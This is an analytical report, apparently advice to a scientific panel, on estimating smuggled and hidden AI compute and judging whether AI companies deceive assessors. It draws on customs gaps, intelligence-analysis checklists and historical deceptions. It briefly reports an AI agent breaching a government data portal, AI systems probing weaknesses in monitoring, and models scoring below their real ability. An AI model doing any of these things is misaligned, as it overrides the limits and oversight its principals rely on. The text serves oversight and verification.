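| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, known cases | To the end of 2025 | 530,000 H100e | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, sellers | To the end of 2025 | 700,000 H100e | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

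Epoch AI also took its assumptions about sellers largely from CNAS. A panel that counted these as three separate confirmations would be counting one set of guesses about Chinese dealers three times. The known cases are the main new evidence.

Most of the remaining disagreement is about which chips smugglers moved. Epoch AI's combined count of chips is only about 23 per cent higher than the count it derived from the earlier estimates. But its total computing power, measured in H100e, is 47 per cent higher, mainly because it assumed that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Blackwell, Nvidia's newer and faster generation.

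For many purposes, uncertainty about smuggling matters less than these ranges suggest. China had roughly 1.2 million H100e from legal imports and its own factories. Adding 290,000 smuggled H100e gives a national total of about 1.5 million, and adding 1.6 million gives 2.8 million, so a more than fivefold difference in smuggling less than doubles the total. The legal part is also uncertain. In a note on AI computing, Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat their figures for China's verified systems as lower bounds because information about the country's computing infrastructure is so limited.

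### A gap in the trade figures

Customs records offer a check that does not depend on reporters or dealers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page reported in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia for 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports.

Smuggling would explain the direction of the gap, because someone taking restricted servers out of Malaysia has good reason to hide them from the authorities there but much less reason to hide them from Chinese customs. If the missing $3.2 billion was spent on the same mix of equipment as in the Supermicro case, it bought about 180,000 H100e. The panel could not add this to the other estimates, because they may already include the same servers. Megaspeed's data centres, for example, are in Malaysia.

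The gap could also have innocent explanations. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where the goods are going. If a Malaysian factory sells servers to a distributor in Hong Kong, who sells them on to Shanghai, Malaysia will correctly record an export to Hong Kong and China will correctly record an import from Malaysia. Goods that pass through a free-trade zone may also be missing from one country's figures. Import values normally include freight and insurance, but these could account for only a small part of such a large gap.

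The contents of the shipments are also uncertain. Customs codes do not distinguish AI servers from cheap laptops, as Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* pointed out about Taiwanese exports. Some of the $3.8 billion may be ordinary computers that anyone can sell to China.

A panel could test these explanations without special access. It could check whether Malaysia's recorded exports to Hong Kong and Singapore are large enough to account for the gap, whether the gap widened when the United States tightened its rules, and whether similar gaps exist for goods that nobody needs to smuggle, such as washing machines. Until someone runs these tests, Epoch AI's wording, that the data are "consistent with" smuggling, is about right. Suppose the panel is 70 per cent sure that large-scale smuggling runs through Malaysia, and thinks such a gap is twice as likely with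 that smuggling as without it. The gap then raises its confidence to 82 per cent.

### Nvidia's admission

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting the company's chips to China. *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China* (Droulers, 2025) reports that Huang also considered the hardware too large to smuggle easily. According to the later Supermicro indictment, $510 million worth of servers reached China in April and May 2025.

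Huang's position had changed by 3 December 2026. He told a US Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time he had acknowledged that smugglers had taken the company's advanced chips to China.

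The admission is credible because it was against Nvidia's interest, but it does not narrow the estimates. Every figure between 290,000 and 1.6 million is already based on the assumption that smuggling happens, so the admission fits all of them equally well. Huang may also have relied on the same indictments and news reports that Epoch AI used.

The earlier statement may have been false without being deceptive. Nvidia had a motive to play down smuggling, since tighter controls would reduce its sales, but a supplier several steps away from the final buyer may not know where its products end up. To judge that, the panel would need to know what Nvidia's staff had told Huang by May 2025. Either way, the panel should have given the denial little weight at the time, because someone who has not looked hard for smuggling can truthfully report seeing no evidence of it.

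### How much a secret project could divert

A panel cannot tell from estimates of past smuggling how much computing power a government could hide if it tried hard. The forecasting group AI Futures Project tried to estimate this for a possible agreement between the United States and China. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a future in which the two countries slow AI development and move their chips into data centres that each side can inspect. A government that expected such an agreement might set some chips aside before the inspectors arrived.

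The group estimates that a well-run Chinese effort, beginning a year before the agreement, could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. It puts an 80 per cent probability on that range. The scenario has a world stock of about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, so the hidden share would be 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e. In one branch of the scenario, the secret project has about 500,000.

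The estimate assumes that the United States carries out the group's recommended policies competently and that most chips are easy to find. Rodriguez and Cox state in a summary of the plan that about 99 per cent of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, explains that investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of chip designers and manufacturers. Auditors inside the factories would track new chips.

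Outsiders are far from this today. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, only 15 per cent of frontier AI chips had been traced to specific buildings. Two governments with access to factory records and the right to inspect could do far better, but a scientific panel should not use their detection rate in its own work.

By Epoch AI's central estimate, smuggled chips in China made up about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which is already more than the group's upper limit. The two figures can both be right because they measure different things. Smugglers had at least two years to move the 3 per cent, under weaker controls, and some of their activity left plenty of evidence. Many of the chips also went to commercial buyers who might declare them under an agreement. Even so, the comparison is a reason to ask how much the lower figure depends on enforcement that nobody has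 yet achieved.

The AI Futures Project thinks a hidden project of this size would progress slowly because it would have much less compute than the declared projects. Astral Codex Ten reports a calculation that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive lead. Critics have disputed this conclusion for several reasons.

One objection is that a secret project might not need much compute. Some readers who discussed the scenario with the AI Futures Project online thought researchers would probably find a far more efficient way for AI to learn. Since the plan requires companies to publish their research, a hidden project could use the discovery too. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* replies that sudden advances that work with far less compute than the leading systems use have been rare. That record is fair evidence, but it comes from a period when humans did nearly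 all the research, and it may be a poor guide once AI systems do most of it.

*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, from Forethought, a research group that broadly supports the plan, expresses doubt that inspectors could detect violations quickly and reliably when a government was trying to deceive them. Detection would be especially doubtful if that government had millions of expert-level AI systems searching for weaknesses in the monitoring. A state that could fool the monitors at a declared data centre would not need to hide any chips. The 1.4 per cent would then be irrelevant, because the violation would take place on compute that had already been counted.

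Two other arguments suggest that the danger is smaller. One participant in the online discussion believed that most AI chips fail after about five years of use. If so, a project that could not replace its chips would have few left by the time it was supposed to take the lead. Engineers could check this claim against failure records from existing data centres. The same participant guessed that spies would have a more than 70 per cent chance of uncovering a secret project, though much depends on how many people the project employs.

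The AI Futures Project's figure estimates how much compute a state could hide if it tried. Summarising it as "China may be hiding up to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute" would be misleading. A panel that thought there was a 20 per cent chance of an attempt should report that probability and give the range separately, as the likely amount hidden if the attempt took place.

### What the chips are for

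Even an exact count of hidden chips would not show what they are used for. One broker on Epoch AI's list, who called himself William, arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. The smugglers' use of shell companies is weak evidence of a buyer's purpose, because military and commercial buyers both need to get around the same export controls.

The number of chips one developer can use together also matters. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington research organisation CSIS, argues that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough compute in at least one laboratory to match American capabilities. If 660,000 H100e were spread evenly among 1,000 buyers, each would have 660, too few for a leading model. Concentration is at least partly visible from outside. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia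 had 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

The developer's skill also matters. A team whose methods need half as much compute will get as much from 250,000 H100e as an ordinary team gets from 500,000. Misjudging a team's efficiency by a factor of two would therefore matter as much as a twofold error in counting its chips, and satellite photographs and customs records don't help analysts judge efficiency.

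The panel can use compute to estimate an upper limit on what a hidden program could have done. By Parshall's figures, a training run of 10²⁷ operations over two years needs about 20,000 H100 chips, so 500,000 hidden H100e could support 25 such runs at once. But chips can sit unused in a warehouse for lack of electricity, and training runs can fail. To find out whether anyone completed a run, and whether the model was any good, the panel would need the model's output or testimony from someone who had used it.

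## Use the record of past conduct

Most people who have used an unreleased model work for the company that made it, and the company decides which outputs to show. How far a panel should trust such evidence depends partly on whether the company has misled people before.

*Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2021) excerpts all four questions of the past-practice checklist from Heuer and Pherson's textbook. Does the adversary have a history of deception? Do the present circumstances fit that pattern? If not, are there other historical precedents? If there are none, have circumstances changed in a way that would explain a deception now?

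All four questions concern reasons for suspicion, so an analyst could answer them about an honest company without recording anything in its favour. The record should therefore include occasions when the subject told the truth, especially when it would have gained from lying.

Each entry in the record should state what the subject said or hid, what pressure it was under, whom it misled, how the truth came out and how long that took. It should also separate court findings and admissions from accusations, and name the actor precisely. "Huawei" or "a broker in Tampa" is specific enough, but "China" is too broad to help predict anything.

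### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The treaty bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. Within two years the Soviet leadership had begun a large expansion of its weapons program under cover of a new organisation, Biopreparat. Biopreparat also produced civilian vaccines and antibiotics, so it had a good reason to own fermenters and study dangerous microbes. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, later estimated that the whole program employed about 60,000 people.

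In April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk leaked anthrax spores, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1988 they sent doctors to the United States to present the medical evidence, and several American scientists found the account plausible, among them the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson. American intelligence had suspected a weapons accident for years, but Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons program only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. British and American experts visited four sites in January 1991, and their hosts still denied working on weapons. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the program in 1992. Two years later Meselson and colleagues published a map showing that on a single day most of the victims had been in a narrow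 strip downwind of the laboratory.

If 60,000 people each independently had a one in 1,000 chance of talking in any month, about 60 would have talked every month. But most of them knew only their own part of the work, few could travel abroad, and they could be imprisoned for talking. Estimates of leaks from a company in an open society don't apply to a state with those restrictions.

Each side also wrongly suspected the other during this period. In 1981 Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state, accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins that had fallen on villages in South-East Asia as "yellow rain". Meselson and others found that the yellow spots were mostly pollen and concluded that they were bee droppings. The US government never withdrew the charge, but most scientists who have studied it reject it. Alibek wrote that he had believed the Americans were running a secret program of their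 own until he toured their former weapons sites in December 1991 and found no sign of one.

A fuller Soviet record from these years looks like this:

| Matter | What outsiders could check | What Soviet officials said | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Very little | That there was no program | Pasechnik described it, and Yeltsin admitted it |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Satellites could photograph the building | That it tracked spacecraft | The foreign minister admitted in 1989 that it broke a missile treaty |
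| Chernobyl, 1986 | Fallout reached Sweden within two days | Nothing at first, then a detailed account that blamed the operators | Later reviews put more blame on the reactor's design |
| Missiles banned by the 1987 treaty | Inspectors could visit the sites | How many it had and where they were | Inspectors watched it destroy 1,846, but it had not mentioned some that it had passed to allies |

Soviet officials were most truthful when others could check their claims. A panel that knew this record should have given considerable weight to a missile count at an inspected site and very little to an assurance about a closed laboratory, even though both came from the same government.

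### An American cover story

From 1956 the CIA flew the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, over the Soviet Union. The US government's civilian aeronautics agency told the public the aircraft studied the weather. On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile brought one down near Sverdlovsk, and American officials assumed the pilot was dead. NASA announced that a weather aircraft had gone missing after its pilot reported oxygen trouble, and displayed another U-2 freshly painted in NASA markings. The State Department denied any deliberate violation of Soviet airspace. On 7 May the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, revealed that the pilot, Gary Powers, was alive and in custody, and within days President Eisenhower accepted responsibility.

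Soviet radar had tracked the flights from the start, and Moscow had protested in private. The cover story therefore misled the American public and America's allies more than it misled the Soviet government. A panel that recorded only "lied about a military aircraft" would miss who was misled.

The U-2 flights were much less serious than a banned biological arsenal, but both governments invented an innocent explanation for an accident to protect a secret program. The American explanation lasted less than a week and the Soviet one 13 years, because Khrushchev had the pilot and the wreckage, whereas the evidence from Sverdlovsk stayed inside the Soviet Union. American candour had little to do with the difference.

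### Shell companies and restricted chips

In AI hardware, much of the recent record concerns Chinese buyers who hid their identities. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party collected cases in a 2026 report. In October 2024 researchers found that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had made a key part of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor, even though Huawei had been under strict American export rules since 2020. The Chinese design firm Sophgo had ordered nearly three million of these parts as if for its own products. Sophgo denied at the time that it had done any business with Huawei.

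Other cases involve finished chips. Prosecutors allege that four people used Janford Realtor, a property company in Tampa, Florida, to export Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. In another case, warehouse workers relabelled chips with an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", and described them as adapters. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants used dummy servers to deceive compliance auditors.

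The committee is arguing for tighter controls, and its list mixes guilty pleas and arrests with press reports. In one of the best-supported entries, the American company Cadence Design Systems agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy and pay more than $140 million over exports of chip design tools to a Chinese military university, which obtained them through front companies.

A false customs label is relevant to the chip count of the laboratory at the end of the supply chain, but it doesn't show that the laboratory would misstate what its models can do. Declaring restricted chips would expose the laboratory's suppliers to prosecution, so the laboratory has a strong reason to leave those chips out even if it is truthful about everything else.

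The committee also cites a complaint by members of Congress that American officials need advance permission to check chipmaking equipment in China, may wait months, and visit under escort by security personnel. If the authorities impose these conditions on everyone, a panel should not enter them in the record of the company it is visiting.

### How common corporate fraud is

A company's record is hard to interpret without knowing roughly how often ordinary companies mislead people. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimated this using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, which had audited about a fifth of large listed American companies. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, these companies had to find new auditors, and journalists and short sellers examined them unusually closely.

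Earlier research had found that Andersen's clients were no more likely to misreport than other companies. If that is right, any higher rate of exposed fraud among them, counting only frauds that began before the scandal, reflects closer scrutiny. Suppose investigators exposed such frauds at 6 per cent of Andersen's former clients and 2 per cent of other companies. Normal scrutiny would then catch at most a third of frauds, and less than a third if the closer scrutiny also missed some.

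Dyck and colleagues' best estimate is that about a third of corporate frauds are detected, with a range of 24 to 45 per cent. Epoch AI borrowed this figure for chip smuggling. After adjusting for undetected frauds, Dyck and colleagues estimated that 10 per cent of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a range of 7 to 14 per cent. On a looser measure, which counts any misreporting beyond clerical errors, their estimate was 41 per cent.

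The estimate has changed over time. In a draft of the study, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2014) estimated that a quarter of frauds were detected and that one in seven companies committed fraud. According to the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*, earlier research had produced figures between 10 and 18 per cent.

"Fraud" here means alleged fraud that companies settled out of court, so nobody proved intent. Lawyers may have been more willing to sue a former Andersen client than another company on the same facts, which would make normal detection look worse than it is. The cases concern what companies told investors or, in some cases, failed to tell them. Sotheby's, for example, was sued for failing to disclose that much of its revenue depended on price fixing.

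None of this gives the probability that an AI company is playing down its best model to a scientific panel. But it suggests that a panel should not start from a probability as low as one in a thousand or as high as one in two.

### A car that recognised the test

In 2013 and 2014 researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust of three diesel cars on the road. Two were Volkswagens that had passed the official laboratory tests, but on the road they emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The third, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so the measuring equipment was probably not at fault.

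Volkswagen's software used signs such as the position of the steering wheel to recognise a laboratory test, and ran the full emission controls only then. For more than a year the company offered regulators technical explanations, and it recalled cars for a software update that did not solve the problem. It confessed in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its models for the following year. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States.

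An assessor who had worked through the past-practice questions in 2014 would have found two relevant cases. In 1974 Volkswagen paid $120,000 to settle a complaint that it had not told regulators about switches that changed how its emission controls worked. In 1998 seven makers of heavy diesel engines settled claims that their software weakened emission controls on the motorway. The 1998 settlement involved other companies, but it was probably the more useful precedent because the trick was the same and the commercial pressure was similar. Neither case would have justified an accusation without the road measurements, but together they were a good reason to be sceptical of the technical explanations.

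The test that exposed Volkswagen compared how its cars performed under examination with how they performed on the road. A panel can make a similar comparison by giving the same tasks to the version of a model that a company submitted for testing and the version it sells.

### The best of 27 versions

A similar difference came to light in April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4. One of the models reached second place on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking users which of two anonymous answers they prefer. Meta's announcement mentioned that the version on the site was experimental and tuned for conversation. The version that people could download came 32nd when the Arena tested it. Unlike Volkswagen, Meta had disclosed the difference, though a reader who saw only the ranking would not have known about it.

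Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the Arena in a single month before the release. Google, OpenAI and Amazon had also used private testing extensively. The site did not require companies to publish every result, so a company could try many versions and release the one with the best score. In the study's simulation, choosing the best of ten versions raised the score by about 100 points.

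Suppose 27 versions are equally good and each score has a typical random error of 10 points. The highest score will then be about 20 points too high on average. If the versions differ in quality, part of the gain is real, because the company has found the one that users like most. New votes on the chosen version would remove the part that came from luck.

The Arena's organisers similarly objected that the simulation treated real differences between versions as chance. They also said that they had announced their policy on private testing in 2024 and listed scores only for released models. Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. Many of them worked for Cohere, whose models competed on the Arena. They disclosed this, and said they began the study after noticing that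 the site showed one of their models to users less often than its rivals.

Companies whose models appeared often on the site also got more data to train on. The study estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 30 per cent. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent lifted its win rate on a related test from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. A company could therefore raise its rank considerably without saying anything false and without improving its model's general ability to the same degree.

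The panel should record this as selective reporting that the site allowed. It is weak evidence about the honesty of any one company, since several took part. But it is a good reason to ask every company how many versions it tested before choosing which score to publish.

### When a company reports late

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. *Information Age* reported in November that the prime minister had called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

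We cannot tell from the two dates whether OpenAI concealed the breach. If its staff discovered the breach in September while searching old logs, slow detection caused almost all of the delay. If they understood it in June and managers decided to wait, the delay was denial, and a reassuring statement to the government in the meantime could have made it deception. If an engineer noticed an odd log entry in June and nobody understood it until August, the case falls between slow detection and denial.

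The panel should therefore ask when anyone at the company first saw a sign of the incident, when someone understood it, when senior managers knew, and when the company told those affected. Only the delay between understanding the incident and telling those affected is evidence of concealment. Similarly, European data protection law normally requires organisations to report a breach of personal data within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, however long ago it happened.

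OpenAI has also volunteered damaging information. *Fortune* reported that by 16 October the company had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June. These disclosures belong in the record too, although a company under government scrutiny has less choice about what to reveal.

A company that takes months to notice what its agents have done may sincerely assure outsiders that nothing has gone wrong. The panel should give that assurance less weight because the company's monitoring is slow, even if the company is honest.

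### What a record leaves out

A record of past conduct includes only the deceptions that someone has exposed. Suppose that 30 per cent of comparable companies have deceived someone, and that a third of those have been caught. About 22 per cent of the companies with clean records have then deceived someone. If only a tenth of the deceivers have been caught, the figure rises to 28 per cent. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence of honesty for a secretive subject than for one scrutinised by a free press and active courts. Likewise, a democracy's longer list of known deceptions may partly reflect how much its journalists and archives have revealed.

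Heuer thought that staff trained to watch for particular warning signs would tend to overestimate the probability of whatever they were watching for. The person who keeps the file may likewise overestimate the probability of deception after spending months collecting examples of it. This is another reason to collect truthful statements as well.

Past conduct is also a poor guide when the situation has changed. Heuer cited research showing that the same person behaves quite differently in different circumstances. People overlook this in others partly because they know how they themselves have acted in many situations, but usually have no such history for anyone else. A good record supplies part of that history. If a company exaggerated to investors while short of money but was candid with regulators in the same year, the panel has learned something about when the company misleads people. Even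 a long-standing pattern can reverse quickly, as when Germany switched from hiding its air force to exaggerating its strength.

A careful deceiver may also build a good record on purpose. Juan Pujol, a Spaniard whom the British ran as a double agent under the name Garbo, sent the Germans a great deal of true information. In the early hours of D-Day, with Allied approval, he tried to warn them that the invasion fleet was on its way, but too late to help them much. Three days later he told them that Normandy was a diversion and the main attack was still to come. They believed him and later awarded him the Iron Cross.

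The motive, opportunity and means checklist covers this with the question of whether the deceiver would have to give up sensitive information to make the channel credible. A deceptive company could publish twenty accurate but unimportant figures with little harm to itself. An honest company would publish them too, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the panel learns very little. Accurate information is better evidence of honesty when revealing it harms the company. Suppose 40 per cent of honest companies would reveal a failed training run just before raising money, but only 10 per cent of those playing down their models would. Such a revelation would lower the panel's suspicion that a company is playing down its models from 10 per cent to about 3 per cent.

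### How far one deception should move the estimate

Suppose a panel starts with a 5 per cent probability that a company is playing down its best model, then learns that the company has been caught deceiving someone before. Assume that 90 per cent of companies that play down their models have deceived someone before, compared with 30 per cent of other companies, and that a third of past deceivers in each group have been caught. Then 30 per cent of companies that play down their models have been caught, compared with 10 per cent of other companies, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the probability to about 14 per cent.

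A closer match between the past deception and the present suspicion justifies a larger change. The figures below are illustrative.

| What the record contains | Companies playing down | Other companies | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any proven deception | 30 per cent | 10 per cent | 3 | 14 per cent |
| Playing down an earlier model to a regulator | 10 per cent | 1 per cent | 10 | 34 per cent |
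| Exaggerating a product to investors | 12 per cent | 10 per cent | 1.2 | 6 per cent |
| No proven deception | 70 per cent | 90 per cent | 0.78 | 4 per cent |

Even after the closest match, the company is more likely than not to be honest about its present model. In the table, most past deceivers in either group have never been caught, so a clean record should reassure a panel less than a proven deception should worry it.

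The chance of being caught cancels out of the first ratio only if it is the same for both groups. If companies that play down their models are better at hiding their conduct, so investigators catch them half as often, the ratio falls to 1.5 and the probability rises only to about 7 per cent.

A second proven deception adds less evidence than the first if both had the same cause. Two false filings from the same department, under the same director and in the same bad year, are closer to one piece of evidence than two. The panel should reduce the ratio further if someone outside the company has confirmed that the director has left and that the company has changed how it checks its filings.

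## Test the sources and the evidence

A company's record of honesty is not enough to show whether a particular number it publishes is right, so the last two of the four checklists examine individual items of information. The third covers where each item came from, and the fourth covers whether it holds up. The questions in the table follow Heuer and Pherson's textbook, with an AI version of each.

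| Checklist | Question | Applied to an AI program |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Could the subject control or manipulate the source? | Does the former engineer still own shares in the company, or have relatives whom a government could threaten? |
| Sources | Why does the assessor think the source is reliable? | Has anyone compared the research firm's earlier chip estimates with later disclosures? |
| Sources | Does the source have direct access? | Did the engineer use the unreleased model, or only hear about it from a colleague? |
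| Sources | How good is the source's record? | How many of its earlier reports turned out to be right? |
| Evidence | Has someone checked the whole chain, including translations? | Who ran the test, on which version of the model, and who turned the answers into a score? |
| Evidence | Does the critical item check out? | If an estimate depends on one broker, how does the broker know? |
| Evidence | Does one kind of source contradict another? | Do the declared chips match the electricity use? |
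| Evidence | Do other sources support it? | Did they find out for themselves, or repeat the first source? |
| Evidence | Is anything missing that ought to be there? | Why does a report with forty test scores omit the one that every competitor publishes? |

In 2025 the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party quoted an unnamed American AI executive who said the US led China by about three months, not the 18 that others had claimed. Outsiders cannot check the executive's record or access to Chinese models, and American AI executives may gain from making the government worry about China. The estimate may still have been right, but a panel could not give it much weight.

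### Why a false account should not quite fit

In a 2002 essay, Whaley and Jeffrey Busby, a magician, argued that every deception leaves at least one incongruity. A fake must lack some characteristic of the real thing or have an extra one, because otherwise it would be the real thing. For example, if a start-up secretly passes its customers' questions to a rival's model, its accounts will show no spending on training, and its service may fail when the rival's does.

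*Cyber Counterdeception*, a chapter written at the American research organisation MITRE, notes that some writers credit this idea to the British physicist R. V. Jones. Jones and Whaley both thought the analyst had an advantage over the deceiver. Others disagree. Scot Macdonald thought that new technologies and channels generally favour deceivers, and Heuer thought the deceiver had a clear advantage. The two sides are partly answering different questions. Whaley and Busby's argument is close to a matter of logic, and it implies only that a clue exists somewhere, which may be on a server that no outsider will ever see.

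The main objection is that true accounts contain incongruities too. People misremember dates, departments round figures differently, and translators make mistakes. If an honest technical report makes 100 checkable statements, each with a 2 per cent chance of containing a slip, there is an 87 per cent chance that the report contains at least one. Even if every deceptive report contains an incongruity, the likelihood ratio for finding one is only 100 divided by 87, or about 1.15.

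Trade figures contain many such discrepancies, as the gap between Malaysian and Chinese records showed. The House committee pointed out that Nvidia's accounts attributed a large share of its sales to Singapore, but less than 2 per cent of its revenue came from chips shipped there. Smugglers may have used Singapore, but Nvidia has explained that many customers handle their invoices there and take delivery elsewhere, which would produce the same discrepancy.

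*Midway Revisited* (Stech and Elsässer, 2004) illustrates the problem with an imaginary case. Detectors pick up krypton gas in a Middle Eastern country, and an analyst who associates krypton with uranium enrichment concludes that the country probably has a nuclear weapons program. But engineers also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks. If the detectors would find krypton 90 per cent of the time with a weapons program and 60 per cent of the time without one, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and finding it raises the probability of a program from 10 per cent to about 14 per cent. (In reality krypton escapes mainly when a plant reprocesses spent nuclear fuel, but this does not affect the reasoning.) Stech and Elsässer add that the country might release the gas deliberately, as a cheap way to frighten its neighbours.

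They also suggest looking at the pattern of incongruities. A greedy informant or a broken sensor affects one channel, whereas a coordinated deception has to keep many channels consistent for a long time. For example, an assessor might find five separate errors in a company's chip figures, all of which make its stock look smaller. If honest errors are equally likely to go either way, five out of five would go in that direction one time in 32. If a company playing down its stock makes 80 per cent of its errors in that direction, the same result would occur about one time in three, so it is about 10 times as likely as with honest errors. But one wrong formula copied into five tables would count as a single error, which would be only 1.6 times as likely.

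### Look through another channel

In *Some Lessons in Intelligence*, a 1993 talk at the CIA, R. V. Jones advised analysts to observe a suspicious thing through more channels and in finer detail, because a false signal that matches the genuine one in one respect will probably differ in another. Jones had run scientific intelligence for Britain's Air Ministry during the Second World War. From July 1943, British bombers dropped strips of foil cut to suit the wavelength of German radar, and the radar operators saw what looked like a sky full of aircraft. But foil makes no engine noise, and because it drifts with the wind, radar that measured speed could tell it from a bomber.

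Just before the Battle of Midway in June 1942, the Japanese navy lost a way to check its radio intelligence about American carriers. Japanese aircraft had seen the carriers *Hornet* and *Enterprise* near the Solomon Islands in mid-May. The carriers then left, and American radio operators imitated their signals so that Japanese listeners would think they were still in the South Pacific. Japan had planned to check Pearl Harbor with seaplanes, but American ships occupied the reef where the seaplanes were to refuel. That left the Japanese relying heavily on radio. *Hornet* and *Enterprise* were waiting near Midway, and their aircraft helped sink four Japanese carriers.

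Stech and Elsässer think a Japanese feint towards New Guinea or Australia might have exposed the trick, because the carriers would not have responded. Jones had recommended experiments of this kind, which force the other side to reveal something. The Americans ran one when they had Midway report in plain language that it was short of water. They then intercepted a Japanese message saying that "AF" was short of water, which confirmed that AF was the Japanese code for Midway. A scientific panel can run an open version by writing a new set of problems, keeping the answers sealed, and asking each company to attempt them on a day the panel chooses.

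Finer detail can also help within a single channel, because a forger may get the average right and the variation wrong. Suppose a company reports that its model answered five fresh sets of 200 questions and scored exactly 80 per cent on each. The scores of a model with that ability would typically vary by nearly three percentage points between sets, and all five would match only about once in 90,000 tries. Identical scores could mean that someone invented the results, or pasted one result five times by mistake. The panel should ask for the model's individual answers, since an honest company can easily supply them and a forger would have to make them up.

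American researchers caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions by testing its cars on the road as well as in the laboratory. Each added channel of evidence makes a deception harder to maintain, provided the deceiver does not control that channel too. Adding channels helps less when a company is playing down its best model, because an unreleased model produces few signals to detect. A model can also score below its real ability, so a high score on sound questions it has not seen before is stronger evidence of high ability than a low score is of low ability.

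### Five ways to judge a defector

People who have worked inside a program can sometimes fill that gap, if the panel can decide whether to believe them. The CIA faced the same decision with Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer whose case divided the agency for years. Nosenko first approached American officials in Geneva in June 1962. He defected in February 1964, ten weeks after President Kennedy's assassination, and said he had seen the KGB's file on the assassin, Lee Harvey Oswald, and that the KGB had never recruited Oswald. The CIA suspected that Moscow had sent Nosenko to say this. It confined him without trial for more than three years, much of it in a specially built cell, but he never confessed to being a plant. An internal review cleared him in 1968, and the CIA later employed him as a consultant.

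Heuer's *Nosenko: Five Paths to Judgment* (1987) sorts the arguments about the Nosenko case by the method behind them. Heuer had a stake in the answer himself. According to *Remembering Richards J Heuer*, an article in a CIA journal, he feared in 1975 that his position in the case would keep him from advancing further in operations.

Each method also applies to claims about AI programs. Suppose an engineer leaves a leading AI company and tells a panel that the company has no model better than the one it sells.

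The motive approach starts from what the KGB would have gained by sending a false defector. It is useful because few organisations go to such trouble without a reason, but a clever analyst can nearly always think of one. The obvious motive was to clear Moscow of the assassination, yet Nosenko had first approached the Americans 17 months before it happened. Those who believed he was a false defector then proposed other motives, such as protecting a Soviet agent inside the CIA. The engineer's former employer would certainly gain from a reassuring message, but so would most of its competitors.

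Other investigators concentrated on anomalies. Nosenko had claimed to be a lieutenant colonel when he was a captain, and had described a nonexistent telegram recalling him to Moscow. This approach uses details people can check, but analysts tend to compare the source with a perfect witness, when genuine defectors also exaggerate their importance and muddle their dates. Nosenko later said he had invented the telegram to hurry the CIA into accepting him. A panel should compare the engineer's mistakes with those of other former employees describing projects from the same years.

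A litmus test compares the new source with one that the analyst already trusts. It can settle a case quickly, but only if the trusted source is reliable. Some CIA officers used Anatoliy Golitsyn as their trusted source. He was a KGB officer who had defected in December 1961 and warned that Moscow would send false defectors to discredit him, so anyone who contradicted him looked false. Golitsyn also insisted that the split between the Soviet Union and China was a sham, which should have made the officers doubt him as a standard. The panel could test what the engineer says about chips against audited purchase records, but it should not test it against its own last report.

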